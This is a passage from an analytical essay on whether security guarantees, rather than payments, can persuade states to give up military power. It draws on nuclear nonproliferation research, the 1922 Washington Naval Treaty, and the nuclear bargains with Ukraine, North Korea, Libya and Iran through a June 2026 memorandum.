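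These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but no one can say how much of that arming better inspection would have prevented. The obstacle can also change over time. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval can make rivals more willing to accept intrusive inspection. When a government that was sure its opponent would cheat becomes less sure, a closely monitored deal becomes worth trying. Vaynman's main example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

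Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be hardest where a capability resembles civilian technology or shares a site with other secrets. A data centre that trains models for companies and for an intelligence agency would have both problems.

If they are right, many bargains failed for reasons that had little to do with what the payer offered. The collapse of a cash deal is then weak evidence against cash, because the other side would have resisted inspectors just as much if it had been offered trade or territory of equal value. Their optimistic result doesn't apply to every cash deal, though. In their model, A always has a reason to keep rewarding B because B can always arm later. A state that gives up something it can never recover has no such protection.

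The form of the offer matters if it can make inspection less dangerous. Iraq feared what its enemies would do with the information inspectors gathered. More money would have raised the reward for letting inspectors in, but it would not have made that information less useful to a government trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

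## How security guarantees replace the power a state gives up

Iraq feared invasion, so it needed protection rather than money. The fourth premise of the argument against cash payments is that a promise of protection can replace part of the power a state gives up.

### Four kinds of protection

In the first example of A and B, the two disputed a prize worth 100, and A had 60 units of power while B had 40. When B gave up 20 units, its expected share fell from 40 to 25. Governments have four main ways to reduce that loss without paying B. In the table, G is a third state.

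| Arrangement | The promise | What it does for B |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | G will defend B if A attacks | Adds G's power to B's own |
| Negative assurance | A will not attack or threaten B | Leaves B weak, but A may not exploit it |
| Reciprocal restraint | A will also give up half its power | Returns the shares to 60 and 40 |
| Outside enforcement | G will punish whichever side breaks the agreement | Leaves B weaker, but makes A's promises safer to rely on |

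States without nuclear weapons have asked for promises of defence and of non-attack since the 1960s, when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounced the bomb. The nuclear powers refused to write either promise into the treaty and made separate declarations instead, often with exceptions. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, expects American allies with a nuclear-armed rival nearby to care most about a promise of defence, and non-aligned states in quieter regions to care more about a promise that nobody will attack them.

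It is hard for a state to promise convincingly both to protect another state with nuclear weapons and not to use them against others. The guarantor has to keep the weapons ready for use, which makes the second promise look less sincere.

A negative assurance also has the same weakness as a promise to pay in instalments, because A can break it once B is weak. Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, relied largely on such promises. A can make its promise more believable by taking a step that would not be worthwhile for an aggressor. Suppose that A gains 10 from reassuring B, and that pulling its tanks back from the border loses it 5 if it is peaceful but 20 if it was planning to use them. Only a peaceful A would pull them back. Knopf takes this reasoning from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who adds that the gesture must not weaken A so much that it is left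 open to attack.

### What a guarantee adds to a weaker state's position

If G is sure to bring 20 units to B's defence, the two together have 40 units against A's 60, and B's expected share returns to 40. B has bought no weapons and doesn't depend on A's goodwill. If A had instead paid B 15 in cash, B would be as well off, but unless it spent the money on arms, it could still expect only 25 from this dispute and from any later one of the same size.

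A guarantee is worth less if B doubts it. If B sees only a 50 per cent chance that G will come, B's expected share is 32.5, so the guarantee makes up half the loss. If G could bring 53 units instead of 20, even a 50 per cent chance would restore B's expected share to 40. A superpower can spare that much for a small ally, which helps explain why governments accept guarantees they don't fully trust.

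A security guarantee has to deter an enemy and reassure an ally, and the ally is usually harder to convince. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that a guarantee needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans.

If state A wants its rival B to give up a capability, A cannot guarantee B's security against A itself. The guarantee has to come from a third party, and a full guarantee cancels the advantage A gains from B's restraint. A would welcome one only if it cared more about removing the danger posed by B's capability than about winning their dispute. The United States didn't face this difficulty with West Germany, because the two were allies and the rival was the Soviet Union. Nearly all the evidence on nuclear guarantees comes from similar bargains between allies.

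### Why a guarantee might be more credible than a payment

A state may trust a defence treaty more than a promise of money, even though no court enforces the treaty, partly because a guarantor has fewer occasions to break its promise. A payer can save money every year by cheating, while a guarantor has to act only if deterrence fails. But if deterrence does fail, the guarantor has a far stronger temptation to break its promise, because keeping it means going to war.

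The guarantor's own interests matter more. Suppose G would lose 50 by fighting for B, 40 if A conquered B, and another 15 in reputation with its other allies if it abandoned B. G would fight, because it would lose 55 by staying out. In the earlier example, a payer that stopped sending money to a disarmed B risked only its reputation. If G had no stake in B's survival, its guarantee would be no more credible than the payer's promise.

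Nuclear weapons make fighting far more destructive. During the Cold War, American officials struggled to convince anyone that they would risk New York to save London or Paris. Narang (2014) recalls in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* that such doubts led Britain and France to build their own nuclear weapons, even though both were allied with the United States through NATO.

Stationing troops on an ally's soil is the usual remedy. The guarantor pays for them before any war begins, and if an attacker kills them, the guarantor will find it harder to stay out. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, argues that allies judge a guarantee more by these troops than by the treaty text, which is often vague, or even by nuclear weapons on their territory. The troops can fight as well as serve as a trip wire. Joint planning also lets the guarantor restrain an ally that might otherwise drag it into a war.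 The effect on the public is less clear, since Sorg found that foreign deployments reduced people's sense that their country needed more defence but did not necessarily make them feel protected.

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances differ widely. Narang cites one count in which they did so a little less than 75 per cent of the time, and an older one in which they defended their allies only about 25 per cent of the time. The newer count is based on what each treaty required, so it doesn't treat staying out of a war the treaty didn't cover as a broken promise. It may still understate reliability, because attackers tend to choose victims whose allies they expect not to intervene.

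American guarantees depend on current politics as well as past behaviour. Dalton (2026) describes domestic and international pressures pushing the United States and its allies towards more transactional relationships. An ally that has to repeatedly renegotiate its protection has more reason to want its own weapon.

### What protection leaves out

A protected state loses some autonomy because the guarantor can attach conditions to its help. Lanoszka notes that in 2018 South Korea's agreements with the United States still barred it from reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. In the 1960s Charles de Gaulle, France's president, valued a French bomb partly because it let France act without asking Washington. The bomb also brought status, which foreign soldiers on French soil would have done little to provide.

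A security guarantee promises help if a state is attacked, but it doesn't replace offensive power. A government that wants to seize territory or intimidate its neighbours therefore gains little from one. Guarantors try to limit their promises to defence, because a confident ally may press its claims harder and start a war. Knopf therefore expects assurances to work best on states that want weapons because they feel insecure.

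Lost economic growth was a smaller obstacle to renouncing nuclear weapons than it would be to renouncing a technology that drives the whole economy. West Germany and Japan kept civilian industries that could enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, so their security guarantees had to replace only the weapons they gave up. A defence treaty would not replace the income a state lost by giving up frontier AI.

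### The statistical evidence on guarantees

States seek protection because they are in danger, and danger also makes them want nuclear weapons. Simple counts of the states that considered such weapons can therefore make security guarantees look ineffective even if they work. Twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons, according to figures that Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, takes from the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy. Lanoszka counts about 30 states that have at least considered building a bomb since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States.

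Researchers try to correct for this statistically by comparing states that face similar threats and have similar industrial capacity. They estimate how a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state changes the chance that a country starts or completes a nuclear weapons programme, usually treating each country in each year as one observation. Knopf reviewed three such studies from 2004 to 2009. All three found that a pact lowered the risk, but the result was statistically significant in only some versions of each calculation, and the effect was smaller than that of threats or economic and technical capacity. But Narang cites two studies in which states with guarantees were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

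In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) made security guarantees the main subject instead of one variable among many. They improved the data on which states had guarantees and explained why earlier results conflicted. In *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report that Bleek and Lorber found states with guarantees less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and that they found this result to be robust.

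In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) divided protection into alliances, foreign troops and foreign nuclear weapons stationed on a state's territory. Reiter found strong evidence that stationed nuclear weapons reduce a state's desire for its own bomb, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that troops do. Reiter also noted that some threatened states refuse foreign nuclear weapons because they fear being dragged into someone else's war.

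Reiter's result on troops need not contradict Lanoszka's argument, because they address different questions. Reiter tests whether hosting troops goes with less interest in nuclear weapons, while Lanoszka argues that interest rises when the guarantor suddenly withdraws them. Guarantors also tend to send troops where the danger is greatest, which could hide the troops' effect in the statistics. The measures that reassure an ally may also differ from those that deter its enemy. Fuhrmann and Sechser's article for the LSE (2014) reports that public alliance commitments have deterred attacks better than nuclear weapons stationed abroad.

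Narang examined why some guarantees work better than others. The data cover 64 states that had a defence pact with a nuclear power at some time between 1950 and 2001, with 2,245 yearly observations. Narang compared pacts with and without three features that make them harder to negotiate or break, adjusting for each state's income and number of neighbours.

| Feature of the pact | Estimated fall in the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year |
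|---|---|
| Conditions that specify when the promise applies | 12.6% |
| Economic cooperation, such as aid or trade concessions | 11.7% |
| The closest military integration, such as joint command or shared bases | 19.7% |

These are relative changes in a small risk. If 20 in every thousand protected states pursued a bomb in a given year, the closest military integration would cut that to about 16. The estimates are preliminary. The result for conditions was at best weakly significant, and the one for economic cooperation was significant only when Narang tested it separately. Still, the economic result matters for the case against cash because it suggests that economic benefits can strengthen a guarantee, even if they cannot replace it.

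Mark Bell's 2016 reanalysis casts doubt on this whole body of research. Bell took 31 variables from earlier studies, tried them in many combinations and tested how well they predicted cases left out of the calculation. Solingen and Malnight (2023) report in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that none of the variables consistently explained or predicted which states sought nuclear weapons. That includes security guarantees, but Bell warned that a weak correlation doesn't prove a variable has no effect.

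Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so a few decisions about how to classify a country can change a study's results. Narang's introduction, for example, lists South Korea and Taiwan among the states that did not pursue nuclear weapons, while Miller lists both among those that explored or pursued them. The causes of proliferation may also have changed. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) points out that most studies assume the same factors mattered in 2010 as in 1945, although the technology has become easier to obtain and the NPT has come into force. On balance, the statistics suggest that guarantees reduce proliferation, but they are too uncertain to show by how much.

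### West Germany: protection with a threat attached

West Germany had perhaps the strongest guarantee the United States has ever given. Hundreds of thousands of American troops lived there, and under a NATO plan West German soldiers had physical access to American nuclear weapons. Yet its leaders took an interest in nuclear weapons of their own, and in 1957 and 1958 they discussed producing them jointly with France and Italy.

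This fits poorly with Monteiro and Debs's (2014) argument in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state wants the bomb only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers. Gerzhoy argues instead, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, that a threatened state can never be certain its protector will stay, so it wants both the guarantee and the bomb. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the state builds the bomb and promise to stay if it doesn't.

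An example shows why the protector needs both a guarantee and a threat to withdraw it. Suppose B's position is worth 45 with protection and a bomb, 40 with protection alone, 35 with a bomb alone, and 25 with neither. If protection is unconditional, B builds the bomb because 45 is more than 40. If building it would end the protection, B holds back because 40 is more than 35. But if B expects the protector to leave anyway, it builds the bomb because 35 is more than 25. Korda (2018) draws a similar conclusion from history, that guarantees alone or threats alone are likely to encourage an ally to keep its nuclear options open.

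Gerzhoy concludes that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions only because the United States combined such pressure with assurances. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969. Miller finds the evidence convincing but says the theory leaves open how much reassurance is enough. In the 1960s the United States dropped its plan for a NATO fleet with multinational crews sharing control of nuclear missiles. West German interest in the bomb then revived, even though American troops were still there.

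West Germany helped pay the United States for its protection. Under agreements made in the 1960s, it bought about $1.35 billion of American arms every two years to offset the cost of the American troops stationed there. A compensation fund could hardly have persuaded a rich country to do without protection it was paying for.

### South Korea and Taiwan: coercion and relapse

South Korea became interested in building a nuclear bomb after the United States reduced its military protection. In 1970 and 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea, roughly a third of its force there, and President Park Chung-hee soon started a secret weapons programme. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed him to stop. South Korea ratified the NPT and cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

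Then Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States should protect South Korea with its nuclear umbrella, as it did Japan. South Korea was already under that umbrella and had American nuclear weapons on its soil. The ambassador reported the suggestion as a sign of ignorance, but it also showed how little the existing promise reassured people once the troops seemed likely to leave. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but South Korean breaches of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

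Taiwan also resumed secret research after closing its reprocessing work under American pressure in the late 1970s. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after recognising the government in Beijing, so it could no longer threaten to withdraw from the treaty. It still made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of the programme.

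Lanoszka uses cases like these to question Gerzhoy's account. If an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, threatening to abandon it should make it want one more. Lanoszka thinks the guarantor's best lever is the ally's dependence on it for trade, finance and technology. In the example above, if B would lose 15 in trade and reactor fuel by building a bomb, it would have 30 with protection and a bomb but 40 with protection alone. It would then hold back even if the guarantor never threatened to withdraw protection.

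The South Korean case can't settle the argument, because the United States threatened both the alliance and the financing of a civilian reactor. The 1988 Taiwanese case fits Lanoszka's account better, though Taiwan still depended on the United States for arms as well as trade. Lanoszka also thinks an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier to prevent than to reverse, and both relapses support this.

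If Lanoszka is right, economic losses helped persuade these governments to give up a powerful weapon, so they did weigh money against power to some extent. That weakens the argument that money rarely buys strategic restraint. But the United States was threatening to take benefits away, which is different from paying a state to accept weakness. South Korea and West Germany also kept their protection when they gave in, so each lost much less power than an unprotected state would have.

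### States that held back without a guarantor

Etel Solingen raises a broader objection. Britain, France and North Korea all sought nuclear weapons while they had nuclear-armed allies, whereas Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Libya gave up their weapons programmes without one. Solingen's explanation starts with domestic politics. Leaders who want foreign trade and investment have more to lose from a nuclear programme that would frighten partners away than leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism. In this account, economic openness can explain much of the restraint that the fourth premise attributes to security.

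The four cases without guarantees show that protection isn't always necessary. But they weaken the premise less than they seem to, because some of these states faced little danger or found another way to reduce it. Argentina and Brazil used reciprocal restraint, and in 1991 set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. South Africa dismantled its six bombs after Cuban troops had begun leaving Angola and as the Cold War was ending. Libya's decision involved an assurance that the United States would not seek to overthrow its government.

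Guarantees can also follow restraint instead of causing it. According to Knopf, Maria Rost Rublee found that some states strengthened an alliance only after deciding against the bomb. Ariel Levite suggests that others, such as Italy, may only have been bluffing about a bomb to win closer ties with an ally. In both situations, a researcher would find a guarantee alongside restraint and could easily overestimate the guarantee's effect.

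### Outside guarantees in civil wars

Civil wars are a harsher test, because the weaker side often has to surrender its weapons to its recent enemy. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) examines 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held formal peace talks in 17 of them, and eight of those talks led to a successful settlement. Only 20 per cent of the civil wars therefore ended through negotiation, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states.

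Walter attributes the failure of civil war negotiations to the commitment problem. The sides in a civil war usually have to merge or disband their armies to make peace, whereas two states can keep theirs. This makes each side vulnerable just when it has least reason to trust the other. Walter found that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed otherwise, regardless of the combatants' goals, ideology or ethnicity.

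Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), covers more wars. Of 37 negotiations between 1940 and 1992, 23 produced a signed agreement, but the parties failed to carry out ten of those. In Angola, for example, the United Nations sent only about 350 military observers to monitor the 1991 peace agreement, and the war resumed the next year.

Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep, and that their presence still cuts the risk of another war by more than half. This suggests that outsiders don't just choose easy cases where peace would have lasted without them. Monica Duffy Toft has challenged the emphasis on settlements, arguing that peace lasts longer after one side wins, particularly if the winners are rebels.

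Rwanda shows how quickly a guarantor can leave. Its 1993 peace agreement came with a UN force of about 2,500. When the genocide began in April 1994, extremists killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. The guarantee had depended on governments with little of their own at stake, like a guarantor G that loses nothing if state A conquers state B.

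### Limits on ships and bases in the Pacific

States can also protect each other without a guarantor, by limiting what each can do. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for the largest navies, limiting the battleship fleets of Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each, Japan's to 315,000, and those of France and Italy to 175,000 each. No signatory was paid, but all saved the cost of a building race. Japan, which was spending about a third of its national budget on the navy, had the most reason to want that saving.

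Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American total and received 60. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 per cent larger than the defender's, and the agreed ratio gave the United States a bigger advantage than that. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew Japan would settle for 60 per cent. In return for accepting the lower ratio, Japan obtained a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam.

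The limit on bases gave Japan far more security in its home waters than a few extra battleships would have. A rule of thumb at the time was that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles it sailed from its base. The American fleet sailing from Hawaii, about 3,400 nautical miles from Japan, would have arrived with the strength of roughly 347,000 tons, only 1.1 times Japan's. Sailing from a new base on Guam, about 1,400 miles away, it would have had the strength of some 450,000 tons, more than 1.4 times Japan's.

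The treaty held for 14 years, but it had weaknesses from the beginning. It didn't limit the number of cruisers, so countries competed to build those until another treaty covered them in 1930. Many Japanese officers also found the inferior ratio humiliating, even if it protected the home islands well. The same settlement ended Japan's 1902 alliance with Britain and replaced it with a promise by four powers to consult each other, which obliged nobody to defend Japan.

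Japan's aims changed as well. After it invaded Manchuria in 1931, its leaders needed a navy that could keep other powers out while they expanded in China, and the treaty's limits, designed for mutual defence, did not allow one. In 1934 Japan demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States. When they refused, it gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

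The main penalty Japan faced for leaving the treaty was that the United States could outbuild it, but for years Congress had not even paid for all the ships the treaty allowed. In July 1940 Congress approved a 70 per cent increase in the fleet. Japanese naval leaders could see that their position would soon become much worse, and they attacked before most of the new ships were ready.

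## What nuclear bargains paid in money and what they paid in security

In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and in return its rivals gave up bases they would have needed to attack it. Ukraine, North Korea, Libya and Iran have since given up nuclear weapons or accepted limits on nuclear programmes, but none obtained a concession like that. Instead, other governments offered them money or goods, promises about their security, and relief from sanctions or other pressure. Iran appears twice in the table because it has negotiated two packages.

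| Bargain | Money and goods | Security promises | Pressure lifted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | Reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in its warheads; at least $175 million towards dismantling | Respect for its borders and no attack, but no promise of defence | Ukraine avoided isolation and trouble over international loans | The warheads left by June 1996; Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |
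| North Korea, 1994 | Power reactors and fuel oil | American assurances | Sanctions relief and a path to normal relations | The deal collapsed after eight years; first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya, 2003 | Trade and investment once sanctions ended | No formal guarantee | Sanctions relief, which came slowly | NATO air forces helped rebels overthrow the government in 2011 |
| Iran, 2015 | Oil income and access to its own frozen funds | None | Sanctions relief | The United States left in 2018; Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025 |
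| Iran, June 2026 | A plan for at least $300 billion; access to frozen funds | A mutual promise not to attack | An end to the naval blockade; waivers for oil sales | Fighting resumed in July; no final deal by early December |

Sanctions relief fits in two of these columns. Like a payment, it brings in income, but the money is the recipient's own, earned from its oil or held in its accounts. The government that lifts the sanctions gives up little by doing so and can easily reimpose them.

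### Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left the world's third largest nuclear arsenal in Ukraine. Pifer recounts in *The Trilateral Process* that talks between Ukraine and Russia on removing the weapons appeared to break down in September 1993, and that the United States then joined the talks. Presidents Bill Clinton, Leonid Kravchuk and Boris Yeltsin signed the *Trilateral Statement* in Moscow on 14 January 1994.

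Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them. To compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads, Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) records that the presidents wanted these deliveries to be simultaneous. Ukraine had 28 and a half months, until the end of May 1996, to send the rest, and it met that deadline.

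Neither side had to trust the other for long. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads, and it would have given up only the latest batch without getting fuel in return. The same method let A buy B's power in stages in the earlier example.

The fuel compensated Ukraine for the uranium as a material. If the fuel was enriched to 4 per cent, a normal level for a power station, making 100 tons of it would take about 3.7 tons of weapons uranium, at 90 per cent, blended with natural uranium, at 0.7 per cent. That is about 18 kilograms for each of the 200 warheads, a plausible amount for one warhead. Ukraine therefore received roughly what its uranium was worth to an electricity company, and nobody put a price on the warheads' power to deter an attack.

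### What the Nunn–Lugar money paid for

The United States also helped Ukraine dismantle its missile silos and the missiles and bombers that would have carried the warheads, with money from the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after the two senators who proposed it in 1991. By January 1994 the United States had agreed to provide nearly $800 million to Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, including at least $175 million for Ukraine. By March it had committed $177 million to Ukraine and planned another $175 million over two years. Some of this money was for converting arms factories to civilian work.

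The costs of dismantling are abatement costs, like the cost of new filling machines in the refrigerator factory. If the loans and trade that Ukraine expected from becoming a non-nuclear state were worth less than dismantling would cost, a grant covering the difference was enough. The donor was paying for demolition work that Ukraine already had other reasons to do.

Money helped to settle when and on what terms Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, and perhaps whether it did so at all. Ukraine promised in May 1992 to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, but it then bargained for two and a half years over compensation, security guarantees and help with dismantling. These disputes kept START I, the treaty that cut American and former Soviet long-range weapons, from taking effect until 5 December 1994.

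Russia's own bargain fits the environmental model better. The United States separately agreed to buy reactor fuel made from Russian weapons uranium, which the two governments estimated at 500 metric tons. The uranium came from warheads that Russia was retiring under arms control agreements and other commitments. Russia was selling a surplus, and it kept enough warheads to remain a nuclear superpower.

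### The guarantee Ukraine could not get

Ukraine worried about facing Russia without nuclear weapons and pushed for a binding American guarantee. Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, describes how the United States refused to make any promise that would oblige it to intervene if Ukraine were attacked. Ukraine settled for the Budapest Memorandum, which it signed with the United States, Britain and Russia on 5 December 1994.

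The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to use or threaten force against it, and not to put economic pressure on it. They also agreed to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it became the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult each other if questions arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, although the introduction to Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* describes them as guaranteeing its sovereignty. Most of the memorandum is a negative assurance, a promise not to act against Ukraine, and Russia, the state Ukraine feared, was one of the states giving it.

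A country can receive fuel as it hands over its warheads, but a promise not to invade it has to last for decades after the final warhead has gone. For some years this difference didn't seem to matter. Brookings' *Getting rid of nukes*, written for the twentieth anniversary of the Moscow agreement in January 2014, called the outcome a win for all three countries and judged that Ukraine had satisfied its key demands on security, compensation and aid.

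Within weeks Russia had seized Crimea. It then sent forces into eastern Ukraine, and in February 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Both times, Russia used its permanent seat on the Security Council to veto resolutions against it. The United States and its allies sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but no country sent an army. Högklint argues that Russia's nuclear threats significantly limited Western support.

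### Whether Ukraine had weapons it could use

Ukraine had the warheads on its soil, but Moscow had operational control of them, so on one reading Ukraine gave up nothing of military value. Högklint accepts that Ukraine lacked control but thinks it could have built the warheads into a weapons programme of its own. It would have had to do so under heavy pressure. The United States and European governments warned that keeping the weapons would make Ukraine an outcast and complicate the aid it needed from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Russia would probably have tried to stop it too.

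Ukraine thus gave up a chance of a deterrent. Suppose a working arsenal was worth 100 to it, but the attempt to gain control had only a 40 per cent chance of success and would have cost 30 in lost loans and trade. Trying was then worth 10 (40 minus 30), so any package worth more than that was a good deal. Russia's invasions make the figure of 100 look more reasonable than it did in 1994, but they don't change the other two figures. Like Napoleon when he sold Louisiana, Ukraine was selling something it might not have been able to keep.

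Scholars disagree about how much Ukrainians wanted a deterrent at the time. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that Ukrainians did not then see Russia as an enemy to deter with nuclear weapons, and that Russia's acceptance of Ukraine as a separate country was vital to the deal. This seems at odds with Ukraine's long campaign for a guarantee, but both could be true if the government thought a Russian attack was unlikely and still wanted insurance against it. Either way, Ukraine is a poor test of whether money can buy a working deterrent, because it never had one.

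### North Korea and the fuel it needed to survive

In the early 1990s North Korea lost its communist trading partners and fell into a severe economic crisis. Farago argues that for its leader, Kim Jong Il, security meant preventing an economic collapse that would bring down the regime. Against its military leaders' advice, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994. It promised to freeze and gradually dismantle its nuclear programme in return for power reactors and fuel oil, along with security assurances, relief from sanctions and normal relations with the United States.

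In this case, fuel oil was both an economic good and a source of security for a government close to collapse. Volpe adds that the regime's survival briefly depended on the energy it imported under the deal, and that American officials knew this. That dependence made North Korea's promise easier to believe.

Paying North Korea in oil could only work while the regime was desperate. If the oil is worth 30 to a regime on the edge of collapse and a secret weapons programme is worth 20, the regime has good reason to keep its promise. If the economy recovers and the oil is worth only 10, the secret programme becomes the better choice, even though the payer has delivered everything it promised.

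The freeze on North Korea's known reactors lasted about eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Nobody finished the promised reactors. Each side has since accused the other of breaking the deal first, and both had some grounds.

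In a second deal after the test, North Korea promised to declare and disable its nuclear programmes, and obtained $25 million in frozen funds, thousands of tons of oil, some sanctions relief and removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. By 2009 it had gone back on its promises. Oil had secured an eight-year freeze before North Korea tested a bomb, but it achieved much less afterwards. Volpe contrasts North Korea's reluctance to disable its programme in 2007 with its willingness to promise restraint in 1994, when it had much less to give up.

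The bomb may have made North Korea's regime safer, but the regime's survival since the first nuclear test in 2006 is weak evidence that it did. Högklint credits the bomb with protecting the regime, noting that North Korea has faced no serious attempt at regime change. But nobody had invaded the country in the half-century before the test either, and its artillery could already do terrible damage to Seoul.

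### Libya's disarmament and the 2011 intervention

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. Researchers disagree about whether the invasion frightened Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, into disarming or whether he was completing a change of course he had begun earlier. According to Högklint, he wanted an end to sanctions, acceptance by other countries and a security guarantee that would keep him in power.

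An American assurance about regime change played a part in Libya's decision to disarm, but the formal guarantee Gaddafi hoped for was soon no longer under consideration. By 2005 Libyan officials felt humiliated and cheated. They complained that the rewards were slow to arrive and that Western governments were presenting the disarmament as a result of the Iraq war. The second complaint was not about money, and Western governments could have met it at almost no cost by describing the decision as Gaddafi's own.

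In March 2011, after Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him in October. One of his sons called it "a good lesson for anybody" about trusting NATO countries. North Korean officials said that Libya had been wrong to disarm, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took a similar view.

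Those statements were convenient for the people making them. North Korea had tested its first bomb more than four years earlier and Iran had been enriching uranium for years, so Libya's fate can't have been why they started their nuclear programs. It may still have made them less willing to stop.

Keeping the nuclear programme might not have saved Gaddafi, because Libya had no bomb in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011. An ordinary security guarantee would not have protected him from his own people, so it would have helped him only if it had kept NATO out of the war. No democratic government could easily have promised in 2003 to stay out of any future Libyan uprising, whatever Gaddafi did to suppress it.

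### Iran's deal of 2015

Iran's interest in nuclear weapons came from its war with Iraq. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, cut back the nuclear programme he inherited because he thought nuclear weapons were contrary to Islam. Iraq invaded in 1980, and other countries armed Iraq and overlooked its use of chemical weapons. Farago argues that this experience led Iran to restart the programme despite Khomeini's religious objections.

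The 2015 agreement addressed Iran's economic problems but not this fear. Sanctions had contributed to high inflation and a falling currency. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and severe limits on its nuclear work. Estimates of Iran's frozen assets in the late 2010s ranged from $100 billion to $120 billion, though Iran could not have used all of it freely. No government promised to defend Iran or to refrain from attacking it.

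The deal took effect in January 2016. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from it and reimposed sanctions, ending the payments after 28 months. Iran waited another 14 months before it exceeded the agreed limit on its stock of enriched uranium.

The third premise concerns a state that has lost its power and can't respond when the payments stop, which doesn't quite match this case. Iran had kept its centrifuges and engineers, and it did respond, but the threat of that response didn't keep the United States in the deal. One explanation is domestic politics, since Trump had campaigned against his predecessor's agreement. Another follows from Spaniel's model of concessions, in which a state that can credibly threaten preventive war has no need to pay. An American government that believed it could stop an Iranian bomb by force had less reason to buy restraint.

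The United States and Iran began new talks in 2025. On 9 June Iran rejected an American proposal, reportedly because it ruled out all uranium enrichment in Iran, even for power stations. Three days later the IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel then attacked Iran for 12 days, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Early intelligence suggested the American strikes had done only limited damage. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which left outsiders knowing less about the programme than before.

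### The memorandum of June 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that was meant to lead to a final agreement within 60 days. American officials dictated the text to reporters, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces all 14 points.

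The United States promised to draw up a plan with regional partners for at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran's economy. No environmental fund has come close to that amount. It is almost fifty times everything the Multilateral Fund has budgeted since 1991, and more than seven times the $40 billion in the hypothetical deals that psychologists had offered Iranians. But the promise was only to draw up a plan. The two sides left the method of payment to the final agreement, and the text doesn't include a list of donors or how much each would contribute.

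The security terms also went further than in 2015. Each side promised not to attack or threaten the other. The United States would send no more forces to the region during the talks, and would withdraw its forces from Iran's vicinity within 30 days of a final agreement. A binding Security Council resolution would then endorse the deal. The withdrawal would have changed the military position, much like the 1922 limit on Pacific bases. The resolution would have added less. The Security Council had also endorsed the 2015 deal, but the United States left it three years later, and it can veto any attempt to enforce a resolution against it.

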